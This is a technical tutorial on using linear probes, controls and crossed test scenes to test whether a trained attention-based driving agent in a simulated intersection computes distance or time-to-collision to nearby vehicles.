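# Testing whether a trained agent computes distance or time-to-collision to nearby objects

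## What it means to say that an agent computes distance or time-to-collision

A trained driving agent is a neural network that takes in a description of the traffic around its vehicle and outputs an action, such as slowing down or speeding up. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the actions earn a high score, but nobody specifies how the network gets from the description to the action. A researcher can therefore watch the agent cross a busy junction repeatedly without crashing and still not know how it chooses its actions. The agent may compute how far away each car is or how soon each car would hit it, or it may follow a cruder rule, such as slowing down whenever a car occupies a certain stretch of road.

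Testing whether an agent computes distance is useful only if its inputs don't already include a distance reading. Suppose the inputs are positions, velocities and headings. Distance and time-to-collision are then derived quantities, which means they are not among the inputs but can be calculated from them with a little arithmetic. The open question is whether the network does this calculation.

### An agent that crosses an intersection

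*Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (Leurent and Mercat, 2019) trains an agent to drive one car, the ego vehicle, through a simulated four-way intersection with up to 15 vehicles in view. Steering is automatic, so the agent only chooses between SLOWER, NO-OP (keep the current speed) and FASTER. It receives a reward of 1 when it drives at maximum velocity and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 5 for a collision. The reward has no term for distance, so the agent benefits from keeping clear of other cars only by avoiding collisions.

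Each vehicle, including the ego vehicle, enters the network as a row of seven numbers: its x and y position, its velocity along each axis, the cosine and sine of its heading, and a "presence" flag. *Observations*, a page of Farama's documentation for the simulator, defines the flag as 1 for a real vehicle and 0 for an empty row. The simulator can also supply time-to-collision directly as an input, but Leurent and Mercat's agent does not receive it.

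The network then processes these numbers in three stages. First, an encoder turns each vehicle's row into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers, using the same weights for every vehicle. Second, an attention layer processes the embeddings in two parallel parts called heads. Each head derives a "query" of 32 numbers from the ego vehicle's embedding and a "key" of 32 numbers from every vehicle's embedding. To score each vehicle, it multiplies the query and that vehicle's key entry by entry, sums the products, and divides by √32. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head also derives a list of numbers called a "value" from each embedding, and it outputs the weighted average of these values. The attention layer combines the two heads' outputs with a linear layer and adds the result to the ego vehicle's embedding. Third, a decoder turns this sum into three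 action values. Each action value, or Q-value, estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now, with later rewards counting for less. Outside training, the agent takes the action with the highest value.

This layout restricts where a distance could first appear. The encoder processes one vehicle at a time. If the positions are absolute map coordinates, no number inside the encoder can depend on the gap between the ego vehicle and another car, because the two sets of coordinates do not meet until the attention layer. Absolute coordinates are the default in the current version of the task, according to Farama's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*. (Anyone who rebuilds the agent from that code should know that the default rewards have also drifted a little since 2019: there is now a reward for arriving, and the speed reward rises gradually between 7 and 9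 m/s.)

The agent drives rather well. Leurent and Mercat compared it with two others of about the same size. A plain fully connected network learned to accelerate and crashed often. A network given the scene as a grid learned to brake, but moved only once the intersection had cleared completely. The attention agent learned to slip through gaps, going ahead of vehicles that were far away or slow enough. It appears to weigh distance against speed.

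In *Interpreting autonomous driving agents with attention based architecture*, Dahra (2025) trained a replica with four attention heads instead of two and separate encoders for the ego vehicle and the other vehicles. The replica avoided collisions in most scenarios. Inspecting its weights suggested that it might calculate distance, but Dahra marked this idea as unverified. The first item on Dahra's list of future work is to find out whether the agent computes a distance metric from the other vehicles' x and y coordinates.

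### Distance, closing speed and time-to-collision

If two vehicles' positions differ by Δx and Δy, the straight-line distance between them is √(Δx² + Δy²). Closing speed is the rate at which this distance shrinks. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the distance divided by the closing speed.

If an ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at 14 m/s, the closing speed is 6 m/s and the time-to-collision (TTC) is 30 / 6 = 5 seconds. If the lead vehicle instead travels at 19 m/s, the distance is still 30 m, but the closing speed is 1 m/s and the TTC is 30 seconds. If it travels at 20 m/s or more, the gap never closes, so there is no TTC. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, therefore gives its TTC formula for the case where the ego vehicle is behind the other vehicle and faster. It sets the TTC threshold at 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event and 1 second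 for a near miss.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces time-to-collision to Hayward in 1972 and describes it as the most used measure of how critical a traffic situation is. The measure makes a strong assumption, stated in *PRISMA* (2023), that relative speed and course stay the same. A time-to-collision of five seconds therefore means that the vehicles will collide in five seconds if neither changes. The collision will come sooner if the lead vehicle brakes hard, and may never happen if the ego vehicle brakes.

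Official definitions of time-to-collision tend to be one-dimensional. The Indian braking standard *AIS-185* (2026) divides the distance along the direction of travel by the relative speed along that direction. This works when one car follows another, but cars that meet at right angles, as in the running example, need a two-dimensional definition.

Ranking cars by distance can give a different order from ranking them by TTC. A car 12 m away with a closing speed of 1 m/s is nearer than the car in the first example, but it is 12 seconds from impact rather than 5. An agent that tracks only distance will wrongly rank it as the more urgent of the two.

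### Ways of looking inside

Activations are the numbers that a network produces at an intermediate layer for a given input. In the running example, they include the 64 numbers in a vehicle's embedding and the attention layer's outputs. If the agent represents distance, it does so in its activations.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading a quantity such as distance from a network's activations. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on many scenes, and records the activations h at one layer together with the true distance from the simulator. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to the true distance. If the formula also works on scenes that were not used for fitting, the activations contain information about distance. However, the probe is a separate model that the agent does not use. In *Understanding AI from the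 Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that a successful probe shows that information is present, not that the network relies on it.

Attention weights are easier to obtain because the network already computes them. For each head, they give the share that each vehicle contributes to the output. Leurent and Mercat drew them as lines between the cars, with thicker lines for larger weights. A thick line to an approaching car shows that the head draws information from that car, but not whether the information is the car's position, its speed, or merely its presence.

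An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations while the network runs. A researcher might push the activations in the direction that a probe associates with "closer", remove that direction, or paste in activations from a different scene. The effect on later layers or on the agent's choice of action then shows whether anything downstream depended on the part that changed.

### Decodable, computed, used

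"The agent computes distance" can mean at least three things, which people conflate. A quantity is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the network's activations. It is *computed* if it is easier to recover from the trained network's activations than from either the network's inputs or the activations of an untrained copy. It is *used* if changing the represented value changes the agent's behaviour in the way the quantity predicts.

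A quantity can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't compute it. Suppose that in every test scene the ego vehicle follows a single car down a straight lane, and that the inputs give the other car's position relative to the ego vehicle. The distance is then the x input. A probe will read it almost perfectly from the trained network's activations, and nearly as well from those of a network with random weights. This shows only that the network kept the x input. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by fitting the same kind of probe to the raw inputs. The paper probes for the future positions of surrounding vehicles, and compares driving networks only by how much better the probe on the activations does than the probe on the inputs.

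A network that passes this test for TTC computes it but may not use it. TTC is far easier to read somewhere after the attention layer than in the inputs or in an untrained copy, but the decoder might ignore it and base the action values on, say, the number of cars near the junction. Changing the internal TTC from five seconds to one would then leave the value of FASTER unchanged. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

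Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, give a clear example of language models containing decodable information that they do not use. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still recover the tense of new sentences from these networks. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% after training on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that the networks started from. With random embeddings, accuracy for the same type of network fell to about 61%. The experiment is therefore a weaker example of a network computing a quantity for no purpose.

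The definition of "used" requires behavior to change *in the way that the quantity predicts* because almost any large enough change to the activations will change what an agent does. If the agent uses TTC, then lowering the represented TTC should raise the value of SLOWER relative to FASTER, and raising it should do the reverse. Erratic behavior alone does not show that the agent uses TTC. An agent can also use a quantity without computing it, if the quantity was one of its inputs.

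### The rival explanation: rules of thumb

The main alternative to computing time-to-collision is following one of a few simple rules that give the same behaviour in ordinary traffic. For example, the agent might brake whenever anything is within 15 m.

This rule could work surprisingly well in the running example. In the current code, the other cars enter at about 8 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. If the ego vehicle is almost at a standstill and one of them heads straight for it, that car covers 15 m in 1.9 seconds at 8 m/s, 2.1 seconds at 7 m/s and 1.7 seconds at 9 m/s. An agent that brakes at 15 m and an agent that brakes at a TTC of 1.9 seconds will therefore brake at nearly the same moments, and counting crashes in this traffic is unlikely to distinguish them.

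Unusual traffic would distinguish the TTC agent from the 15 m agent. A car 30 m away that approaches at 20 m/s is 1.5 seconds from impact. The TTC agent is already braking, but the 15 m agent won't brake for another 0.75 seconds. If a car 10 m away approaches at 1 m/s, the 15 m agent brakes even though impact is ten seconds away, while the TTC agent does not. Test scenes that vary distance and closing speed independently are called crossed scenes, and a test without them is unlikely to distinguish TTC from distance.

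The 15 m rule needs at least a rough distance, but a cruder agent might not compute one at all. It could brake if some car's x coordinate lies in one range and its y coordinate in another, which amounts to checking whether a box on the map is empty. These checks never combine x and y into a distance, but they could work very well at a single intersection with fixed lanes. The grid-based agent that waited for the junction to clear behaved much as if it followed such a rule.

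In this simulator, each of the other cars projects its neighbours' positions three seconds ahead at constant velocity, and if it predicts a collision, the car with the lower priority brakes. This calculation is written explicitly in the simulator's code, and it may account for part of the agent's good safety record.

There is evidence for this concern in trained networks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tested six driving policies (trained networks that plan a vehicle's path) in scenarios with pedestrians, and found that collisions correlated with how far a policy planned to drive and not with what it perceived. One of the six, DiffusionDrive, stayed safe because it planned to drive only half as far as a human driver did. Jeon and colleagues point out more generally that a rule such as following the lead vehicle at a safe distance works in most scenes but fails badly in the rare ones that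 make it unsafe. Language models give similar grounds for suspicion. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", although the task seems to call for a proper algorithm. For instance, one neuron responds when the result is a multiple of eight.

Both explanations can be true of the same network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that the network has an internal model of the board, and also that its predictions rely on a variety of brittle heuristics. A driving agent could likewise use something like TTC for the car straight ahead and an empty-box rule for cars from the side. The right answer to Dahra's question would then depend on which car she meant.

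## Choosing the quantity and checking that it is not already given

Before fitting a probe, the researcher should check which numbers the network receives and what training pushed it to predict. The researcher then has to write distance or time-to-collision in a form that a linear probe can fit, and choose scenes that separate it from similar quantities.

### What the inputs already contain

In highway-env, the simulator behind the running example, a setting called "absolute" determines whether another vehicle's x and y are map coordinates or offsets from the ego vehicle. In Farama's example, the ego vehicle is at (5, 4) and another vehicle is at (13, 8). With absolute coordinates, the other vehicle's row contains 13 and 8, and the distance, √((13 − 5)² + (8 − 4)²) ≈ 8.9 m, depends on four numbers from two rows. With relative coordinates, the row contains 8 and 4. The distance, √(8² + 4²),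 then depends on two numbers in one row, so even the encoder could compute it.

This setting is easy to get wrong. Farama Foundation's code for this type of observation uses relative coordinates unless a task overrides them, as the intersection task does. But the continuous-action and multi-agent versions of that task replace the observation settings and leave out "absolute", so they revert to relative coordinates. The task's documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Intersection*, also differs from the source code on whether the agent controls its speed or its steering. The safest approach is to print the configuration from the environment in which the agent trained.

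Published descriptions may not make clear whether x and y are absolute or relative to the agent's vehicle. Leurent and Mercat's definition of a vehicle's state includes x and y but does not specify their origin. Dahra's feature table describes x in words that fit either. The difference matters for Dahra's question because the other vehicles' x and y give a distance on their own only if they are relative.

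The relative setting subtracts the ego vehicle's velocity as well as its position, as Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* shows. If the ego vehicle follows another car down a straight lane, the inputs therefore contain the closing speed (with its sign flipped) and the gap (plus a car length), and dividing the gap by the closing speed gives TTC.

Even with absolute coordinates, distance can depend on only two numbers if the ego vehicle's position barely varies. The code places the origin at the centre of the junction, and the ego vehicle always approaches along the same straight lane, so its x coordinate barely changes until it turns. (This may be why Dahra found large weights on the ego vehicle's y but not on its x, which Dahra listed as a puzzle.) If the ego vehicle also waits at the same spot in every recorded scene, its y coordinate is constant too, and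 distance depends only on the other vehicle's x and y. To make distance depend on all four coordinates, the researcher has to vary where the ego vehicle is.

Other details of the inputs can also reveal distance:

- The simulator lists only vehicles within a certain range, so the presence flag already says that a vehicle is fairly near.
- By default, it sorts the list. In an older copy of the code, Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.road*, the order is by distance along the lane. A plain fully connected network could learn that the second row is usually the nearest car. The attention agent can't, because its output is the same whatever the order of the other vehicles.
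- Clipping removes information. With a range of 100 m, every car further ahead than that has an x of 1. In one printed example from Farama's documentation, this is true of five of the nine other vehicles. No probe should have to recover distances that the network never received, so these vehicles should be left out.

Some agents receive distance or time-to-collision (TTC) directly as input. Highway-env's "Lidar" observation gives the distance to the nearest object in each direction and its relative velocity along that direction. Its "TimeToCollision" observation gives predicted TTCs in one-second bins for several possible ego speeds. For example, if a car 25 m ahead in the next lane travels at 15 m/s, the TTC is 5 seconds at an ego speed of 20 m/s and 2.5 seconds at 25 m/s. Another driving simulator, SMARTS, includes a function that returns the ego vehicle's TTC alongside its speed and steering.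 Finding TTC inside an agent with such inputs shows only that the agent retained it.

### What training asked for

A network can also receive a quantity through its training target. If researchers train it to output TTC, a successful probe for TTC mostly confirms that the training worked. This applies to the models discussed in a later section that were trained on a TTC score. A reward can have a similar effect. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani, 2022) notes that earlier studies of driving agents often included safety risk in the reward. If that risk is a function of TTC, the agent has to predict something close to TTC to estimate its future reward.

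The intersection agent passes this check, because its reward has no term for distance or TTC.

A collision penalty gives the agent an indirect reason to track time-to-collision (TTC). Dahra's agent multiplies each reward by 0.95 for every decision step of delay, so the −5 penalty for a crash two steps away contributes −5 × 0.95² = −4.5 to an action's value, and a crash ten steps away contributes −3.0. An accurate value estimate will therefore tend to be lower when a crash is closer. The agent still has to work out which scenes lead to crashes, so TTC is worth testing for. But a probe on a late layer could pick up this value estimate, which a researcher could mistake for TTC.

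### How much a linear fit gets from the inputs

Even when distance is not an input, it may be almost a linear function of the inputs. R² measures how closely a linear fit matches a quantity, as the share of the quantity's variance that the fit accounts for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the mean.

Suppose the coordinates are relative to the ego vehicle and the other vehicles are spread uniformly over a disc centered on it. A vehicle is then as likely to be at (x, y) as at (−x, −y), and both points are the same distance away. Distance is therefore uncorrelated with both x and y, and a linear fit of distance on x and y has an R² of 0.

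Now fit distance on x² and y² instead. By symmetry, the best fit gives both the same weight, so it amounts to predicting the distance r from r² = x² + y². Take the disc's radius as 1. The area at distance r grows in proportion to r, so the probability density of r is 2r, and the average of rⁿ is 2/(n + 2). This gives:

- variance of r = 1/2 − (2/3)² = 1/18
- variance of r² = 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12
- covariance of r and r² = 2/5 − (2/3)(1/2) = 1/15

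R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, which is (1/15)² / (1/18 × 1/12) = 216/225 = 0.96.

A linear probe can therefore recover distance with an R² of 0.96 from a network that only squares its inputs and never takes a square root. The fit is worst for nearby cars, which matter most for collisions. The best-fitting line is r ≈ 0.27 + 0.8r², so if the disc has a radius of 100 m, the probe places a car that is 10 m away at about 27 m. These errors hardly affect R² because only 1% of the cars are within 10 m. A researcher who cares about collisions should report the error for nearby cars separately.

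If the only object is a car straight ahead, its distance is just the x input. A linear fit on the inputs then has an R² of 1, so the test cannot show whether the agent computes distance.

A quantity with an R² of 0 can still be easy to compute. If cars come equally often from the left and the right, distance is roughly the absolute value of x. A linear fit on x then gives an R² near 0, but a network can compute the distance with just two simple units, one for each side, and a layer of random weights may well contain them. The comparison therefore has to include an untrained copy of the network as well as the raw inputs. The next section explains how to run both.

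With absolute coordinates, computing squared distance requires multiplying numbers from two different vehicles' rows, because (x₁ − x₀)² expands to x₁² − 2x₁x₀ + x₀². Squaring each input separately does not produce the term −2x₁x₀. A high R² for distance is therefore more informative than it is with relative coordinates, as long as the ego vehicle's position varies.

### Writing time-to-collision as a target

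Distance is easy to use as a target because it is always finite. But in the standard formula that Guo and colleagues give, time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite unless the following car is faster than the car ahead.

TTC grows large enough to cause problems well before the closing speed reaches zero. Five scenes with a 30 m gap and closing speeds of 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0.1 m/s have TTCs of 5, 6, 10, 30 and 300 seconds. A linear probe minimises squared errors, so the largest values will affect its fit most. The last scene accounts for about 80% of the variance in TTC, although it is the least urgent.

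There are three common ways to deal with this. The table shows what each does when the gap is 30 m.

| Closing speed (m/s) | TTC (s) | Inverse TTC (per s) | Natural log of TTC | TTC capped at 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.033 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 0.0033 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | undefined | 10 |
| −2 (moving apart) | infinite | −0.067 | undefined | 10 |

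Inverse TTC is the closing speed divided by the gap. It passes smoothly through zero as a car stops approaching, and it is large when a collision is near. Hu, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Vehicle Semantic Intention and Motion*, use it as an input to a network that predicts lane changes, because ordinary TTC becomes infinite when the speed difference approaches zero. (Their written definition of TTC is speed difference divided by distance, which is already the inverse. Anyone who reuses the formula should check the units.)

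Taking the logarithm of time-to-collision (TTC) makes errors proportional, so mistaking 2 seconds for 4 counts as much as mistaking 20 for 40. But log TTC is undefined for cars that aren't approaching. It also makes the test too easy, because log TTC is the log of the gap minus the log of the closing speed. If the activations contain those two logs, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and recover log TTC perfectly, even if the network never combined them.

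A cap is the simplest option. Hu and colleagues use one for a related quantity, the time until a lane change, which they set to 4 seconds for cars that stay in their lane. If most scenes are at the cap, a probe can achieve a high R² mainly by distinguishing approaching cars from all the others. The researcher should therefore check the fit again on only the scenes below the cap.

Inverse TTC is probably the best default for a linear probe. The researcher should choose the form of the quantity before looking at the results, since trying several and reporting the best one overstates the probe's success.

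### When the cars' paths cross

Distance also needs an exact definition. Vehicles in highway-env are 5 m long and 2 m wide, and their coordinates mark their centres. If one car follows another with their centres 30 m apart, the gap between the bumpers is 25 m. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, TTC is then 4.2 seconds rather than the 5 seconds calculated from the centres.

At a junction, dividing distance by closing speed can give a time-to-collision (TTC) for cars that won't collide. Suppose the ego vehicle drives north at 9 m/s and is 20 m short of the point where its path crosses another car's. The other car drives east at 8 m/s and is 30 m short of the same point. Their centres are 36.1 m apart and approach each other at 11.6 m/s, which gives a TTC of 3.1 seconds. But the cars never touch, because the ego vehicle clears the crossing before the other car arrives.

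Guo and colleagues define a two-dimensional TTC that avoids such false alarms. The longitudinal TTC is the time until the follower's front would reach the lead car's rear if both cars kept their speeds and directions. It is infinite if the cars would not overlap sideways at that moment. Swapping the longitudinal and lateral directions in this calculation gives the lateral TTC, and the two-dimensional TTC is the smaller of the two.

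This definition suits lane changes, but it assumes both cars point the same way. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, consider it inadequate for intersections and roundabouts. They convert the lead vehicle's velocity and dimensions into the follower's frame of reference, and extend the measure to trucks with trailers. In 30 simulated cut-ins by such a truck, their measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, while the earlier definition identified 7.

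For cars that cross at right angles, it is simpler to calculate when their outlines overlap. In the example, half the length of one car plus half the width of the other is 3.5 m. The cars overlap in the east–west direction while the other car's centre is within 3.5 m of the crossing point, from 3.3 to 4.2 seconds. They overlap in the north–south direction while the ego vehicle's centre is within 3.5 m of the crossing point, from 1.8 to 2.6 seconds. These periods do not overlap, so there is no collision and TTC is infinite. If the ego vehicle drives at 4.5 m/s instead, its period runs from 3.7 to 5.2 seconds. The cars then first overlap in both directions at 3.7 seconds, which is the TTC. For other angles, the researcher can move both outlines forward in small time steps and record when they first touch.

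The result is correct but discontinuous. At an ego speed of 7.0 m/s, the cars collide in 3.3 seconds, but at 7.1 m/s they just miss and TTC is infinite. Inverse TTC also jumps, from 0.3 to 0. A linear probe will struggle to predict such a target, even if the network represents the situation well.

The time and distance of closest approach vary smoothly instead. Let **r** be the other car's position relative to the ego vehicle and **v** its relative velocity. If both cars keep a constant velocity, their centres are closest at time t* = −(**r** · **v**)/|**v**|², when they are |**r** + **v**t*| apart. In the example, at an ego speed of 4.5 m/s the closest approach is 2.7 m after 3.9 seconds, and at 9 m/s it is 9.1 m after 2.9 seconds. Between 7.0 and 7.1 m/s, the closest distance rises only from 4.7 m to 5.0 m. The time is undefined if the cars have the same velocity and negative if they are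 already moving apart.

These two numbers separate when a collision would happen from whether it would happen, which TTC combines in a single number. For the running example, it makes sense to probe for both and reserve TTC for cars on a collision course.

### Quantities that rise and fall with time-to-collision

A probe that predicts TTC may rely on another quantity that changes with it. This could be distance or closing speed, since TTC is their ratio, or the agent's value estimate, since the collision penalty links value to TTC. It could also be the agent's next action. If the agent brakes whenever TTC is short, the activations just before the output will differ between short and long TTCs simply because they encode "brake". One way to check for this is to use only scenes in which the agent chooses SLOWER and see whether the probe still orders them correctly by TTC.

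An agent that sees images can also estimate TTC from visual expansion, because an approaching car takes up a growing part of the image. A car of width w at distance d spans an angle of about w/d. If the closing speed is c, this angle grows at a rate of about wc/d². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives d/c, which is TTC. The width cancels, and as Lee pointed out in 1976, the calculation doesn't require knowing how far away the object is or how fast it moves. A camera-based agent could therefore compute TTC without computing distance.

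The agent could also use the expansion rate alone, which is a different quantity from TTC. A 2 m wide car 30 m away and closing at 6 m/s has the same TTC as one 15 m away and closing at 3 m/s, but the nearer car's image expands twice as fast.

Sun and Frost separated these possibilities in 1998 for pigeon neurons that respond to looming (approaching) objects. Some neurons tracked time-to-collision, some tracked the rate of expansion, and some tracked a third variable that combines expansion rate with size. The same method can be applied directly to artificial networks by varying an object's size and speed and checking which variable predicts the response. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues trained artificial networks to detect collisions, and some of these networks developed units resembling the loom-sensitive neurons of flies.

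A collision detector can work without computing distance or TTC. *A Visual Neural Network for Robust Collision Perception in Vehicle Driving Scenarios* (Fu, Bellotto and colleagues, 2019) describes one such detector, built by hand and modelled on a neuron that locusts use to avoid collisions. It measures how the brightness of each pixel changes between frames, subtracts a delayed and blurred copy of that signal, and adds up what remains. If the total produces enough "spikes" per second, the model signals a collision.

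In dashboard-camera videos of crashes, this model's spike rate passed the alarm threshold before impact, and in near misses it mostly stayed below the threshold. A probe for TTC would probably do quite well on such a signal in crash videos. But the model also responded more strongly to objects that contrasted more with their background, and TTC does not depend on contrast. Nearby vehicles that overtook or approached could also set off false alarms. For image-based agents, test scenes should therefore vary the approaching object's size and contrast as well as its motion.

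The intersection agent receives no images, but it could still compute something like an expansion rate from its inputs by dividing closing speed by squared distance. This quantity is worth including as a rival target.

### Four crossed scenes

The smallest useful set of crossed scenes combines two gaps with two closing speeds. The expansion rates below are for a car 2 m wide.

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | TTC (s) | Expansion rate (degrees per s) |
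|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |

A representation of distance alone will be the same in both 30 m scenes, although TTC doubles from 5 to 10 seconds. A representation of closing speed alone will be the same in both 6 m/s scenes, although TTC halves from 5 to 2.5 seconds. A representation of TTC should be the same in the two 5-second scenes, even though their gaps, closing speeds and expansion rates differ.

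To build these scenes in the simulator, the ego vehicle can follow another car at 9 m/s, with the lead car at 3 or 6 m/s. The cars' centres must be 35 m or 20 m apart to leave gaps of 30 m or 15 m. If the ego speed is always 9 m/s, closing speed depends only on the lead car's speed, so a probe could read the lead car's speed instead. Repeating the scenes with the ego vehicle at 7 m/s and the lead car at 1 or 4 m/s gives the same closing speeds with different lead-car speeds. The researcher should also vary the pair's position on the road.

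Four scenes are enough to compare individual readings but too few to rely on R². Across these scenes, the best linear combination of gap and closing speed explains 95% of the variance in both TTC and inverse TTC, even though it only adds the two quantities and never divides one by the other. A probe with an R² of 0.95 might therefore be combining separate representations of gap and closing speed itself, so the score would not show that the network had combined them.

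Wider ranges of gap and closing speed make time-to-collision easier to distinguish from a linear combination of the two. With gaps of 10 and 40 m and closing speeds of 2 and 8 m/s, the linear combination accounts for only 85% of the variance in time-to-collision. A full test should use many values across such a range and compare the probe's R² with that of a linear fit on the true gap and closing speed. Only a higher R² than that of the linear fit suggests that the network represents the ratio itself.

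## Fitting a linear probe and the controls it needs

Once the researcher has a target and a set of crossed scenes, fitting the probe takes only a few lines of code. Most of the effort goes into collecting the right scenes and then making the right comparisons, because a linear probe will recover some information from almost any network, even one with random weights.

### Recording the scenes

The researcher freezes the agent's weights and lets it drive. At every decision step, a script saves the inputs, the activations at each layer, the action values, the chosen action, and the true position and velocity of every vehicle. The researcher can then calculate distance and time-to-collision in whatever form the probe needs.

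Ordinary driving is a poor sample for fitting a probe because a good agent seldom comes close to a collision. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) ran an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) behind 15 lead vehicles whose movements came from real driving experiments. The agent's time-to-collision never fell below 1.99 seconds, so a probe fitted on that driving would have no examples of a car one second from impact. Jeon and colleagues had the same problem when they mapped what their driving agents represented just before a crash. They left out every map cell with fewer than 100 collisions, which removed much of the map for the reinforcement-learning agent.

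The researcher therefore has to stage dangerous scenes. They can override the agent's choice with FASTER for a few steps while another car approaches, or place the vehicles directly on a collision course. The intersection agent has no memory, so its activations depend only on the current inputs, not on how the vehicles got there. An agent with memory needs a plausible run-up to each scene. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) compares such data to software test suites, which deliberately cover corner cases.

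Staged scenes should make up a substantial share of the data. If only 1% of the scenes have a time-to-collision below 2 seconds, the other 99% will largely determine the fit.

### Which activations to read

In the running example, each vehicle has its own 64-number embedding before the attention layer. After that layer, only the pooled ego vector remains. It is the sum of the ego vehicle's embedding and the attention layer's output. A probe can take either a vehicle's embedding or the pooled ego vector as input.

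With absolute coordinates, another car's embedding cannot depend on where the ego vehicle is. A probe on that embedding should therefore predict distance poorly when the ego vehicle's position varies. If it predicts distance well, something about the scenes or the coordinate setting is making distance predictable from the embedding.

A stricter comparison fits one linear probe to the ego vehicle's and the other car's embeddings, concatenated into 128 numbers. This probe can only add a function of one car's position to a function of the other's, so it can't compute the product of the two positions that appears in squared distance. If a probe on the pooled ego vector does better, the attention layer has combined the two positions.

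The pooled ego vector summarises up to 15 vehicles, so the researcher has to specify which vehicle's distance the probe should predict, such as that of the nearest car, the car with the shortest TTC, or the car coming from the left. Choosing the car with the largest attention weight is risky because that favours the cars the network encodes best. It is easiest to start with scenes that contain only one other car and add more later.

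The architecture may limit what can be probed. The reinforcement-learning agent that Jeon and colleagues studied merges its representations of vehicles early, so they could probe individual vehicles at only one layer. Another model they studied predicts the paths of many vehicles and has no ego vehicle, so they picked one to serve as the ego vehicle and probed for its nearest neighbour.

### Fitting and scoring the probe

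Ridge regression is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let hᵢ be the activations in scene i, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let yᵢ be the true distance. The probe predicts w·hᵢ + b, and ridge regression picks the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ|w|²

If the rows of a matrix H hold the activations and y holds the distances with their mean subtracted, the solution is

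w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and b is the mean distance. With a single activation and n scenes, this reduces to w = Σhᵢyᵢ / (n + λ). Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary regression, and setting it to n halves the weight.

The penalty matters because many activations are near copies of each other. Without it, the probe can put a large positive weight on one activation and a large negative weight on its near copy, which magnifies a tiny difference that may be noise. The researcher tries several values of λ on episodes set aside for that purpose and keeps the best.

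Rescaling the activations also matters, because the penalty treats all weights alike, and an activation with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) rescales every activation in this way before fitting a probe for whether an agent has just bumped into something. It trains that probe on a million samples drawn at random from ten million. A probe on the intersection agent's 64 activations needs far fewer samples, since it has only 65 numbers to fit.

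A probe can have a high R² and still make large errors. If the distances have a standard deviation of 20 m, an R² of 0.93 leaves a typical error of 20 × √0.07 = 5.3 m, which is more than a car's length. The researcher should therefore also report the error in metres or seconds within the range where the agent decides whether to brake, which can be found from the recordings. If the agent mostly switches from FASTER to SLOWER at TTCs between 1 and 4 seconds, the researcher should report the error for that range.

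Errors in inverse TTC need to be converted back to seconds, because the same error changes the predicted time more when the collision is further off. Suppose the probe is off by 0.1 per second. For a car 2 seconds from impact, it predicts 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5, which converts to 2.5 or 1.7 seconds. For a car 10 seconds from impact, it predicts 0 or 0.2 instead of 0.1, which converts to no collision or a collision in 5 seconds. The error is tolerable for the first car but makes the estimate for the second useless, although the second car hardly matters for braking.

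The researcher then repeats the fit at every layer and for several agents trained from different random starting weights. A jump in R² between two layers suggests where the calculation happens. Comparing agents shows whether the result is typical of the training method or specific to one network. Refitting the probe on the same data from one agent can't show this, because ridge regression gives the same answer every time.

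### Keeping near copies out of the test set

The probe must be scored on scenes it was not fitted on. This is easy to get wrong with driving data because consecutive frames are nearly identical. At ten frames per second, the rate of the recordings Jeon and colleagues used, a gap closing at 6 m/s shrinks by only 0.6 m between frames.

If the researcher randomly assigns 20% of all frames to the test set, 96% of test frames from the middle of an episode will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96). A probe can then score well by associating features that identify the episode with the car's approximate distance in it.

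The remedy is to hold out whole episodes for testing. Rescaling the activations and choosing λ should also use only the training episodes. If the simulator generates episodes from numbered random seeds, the test episodes need different seeds from the training episodes, or some may start out identical to them.

Near copies also make a dataset look larger than it is. If the cars in each episode move predictably from their starting positions and speeds, 50 episodes of 90 frames are closer to 50 independent examples than to 4,500. A probe with 65 adjustable numbers can match the average distance of all 50 episodes without having learned anything general. Because frames within an episode are not independent, error bars should come from resampling episodes, not frames.

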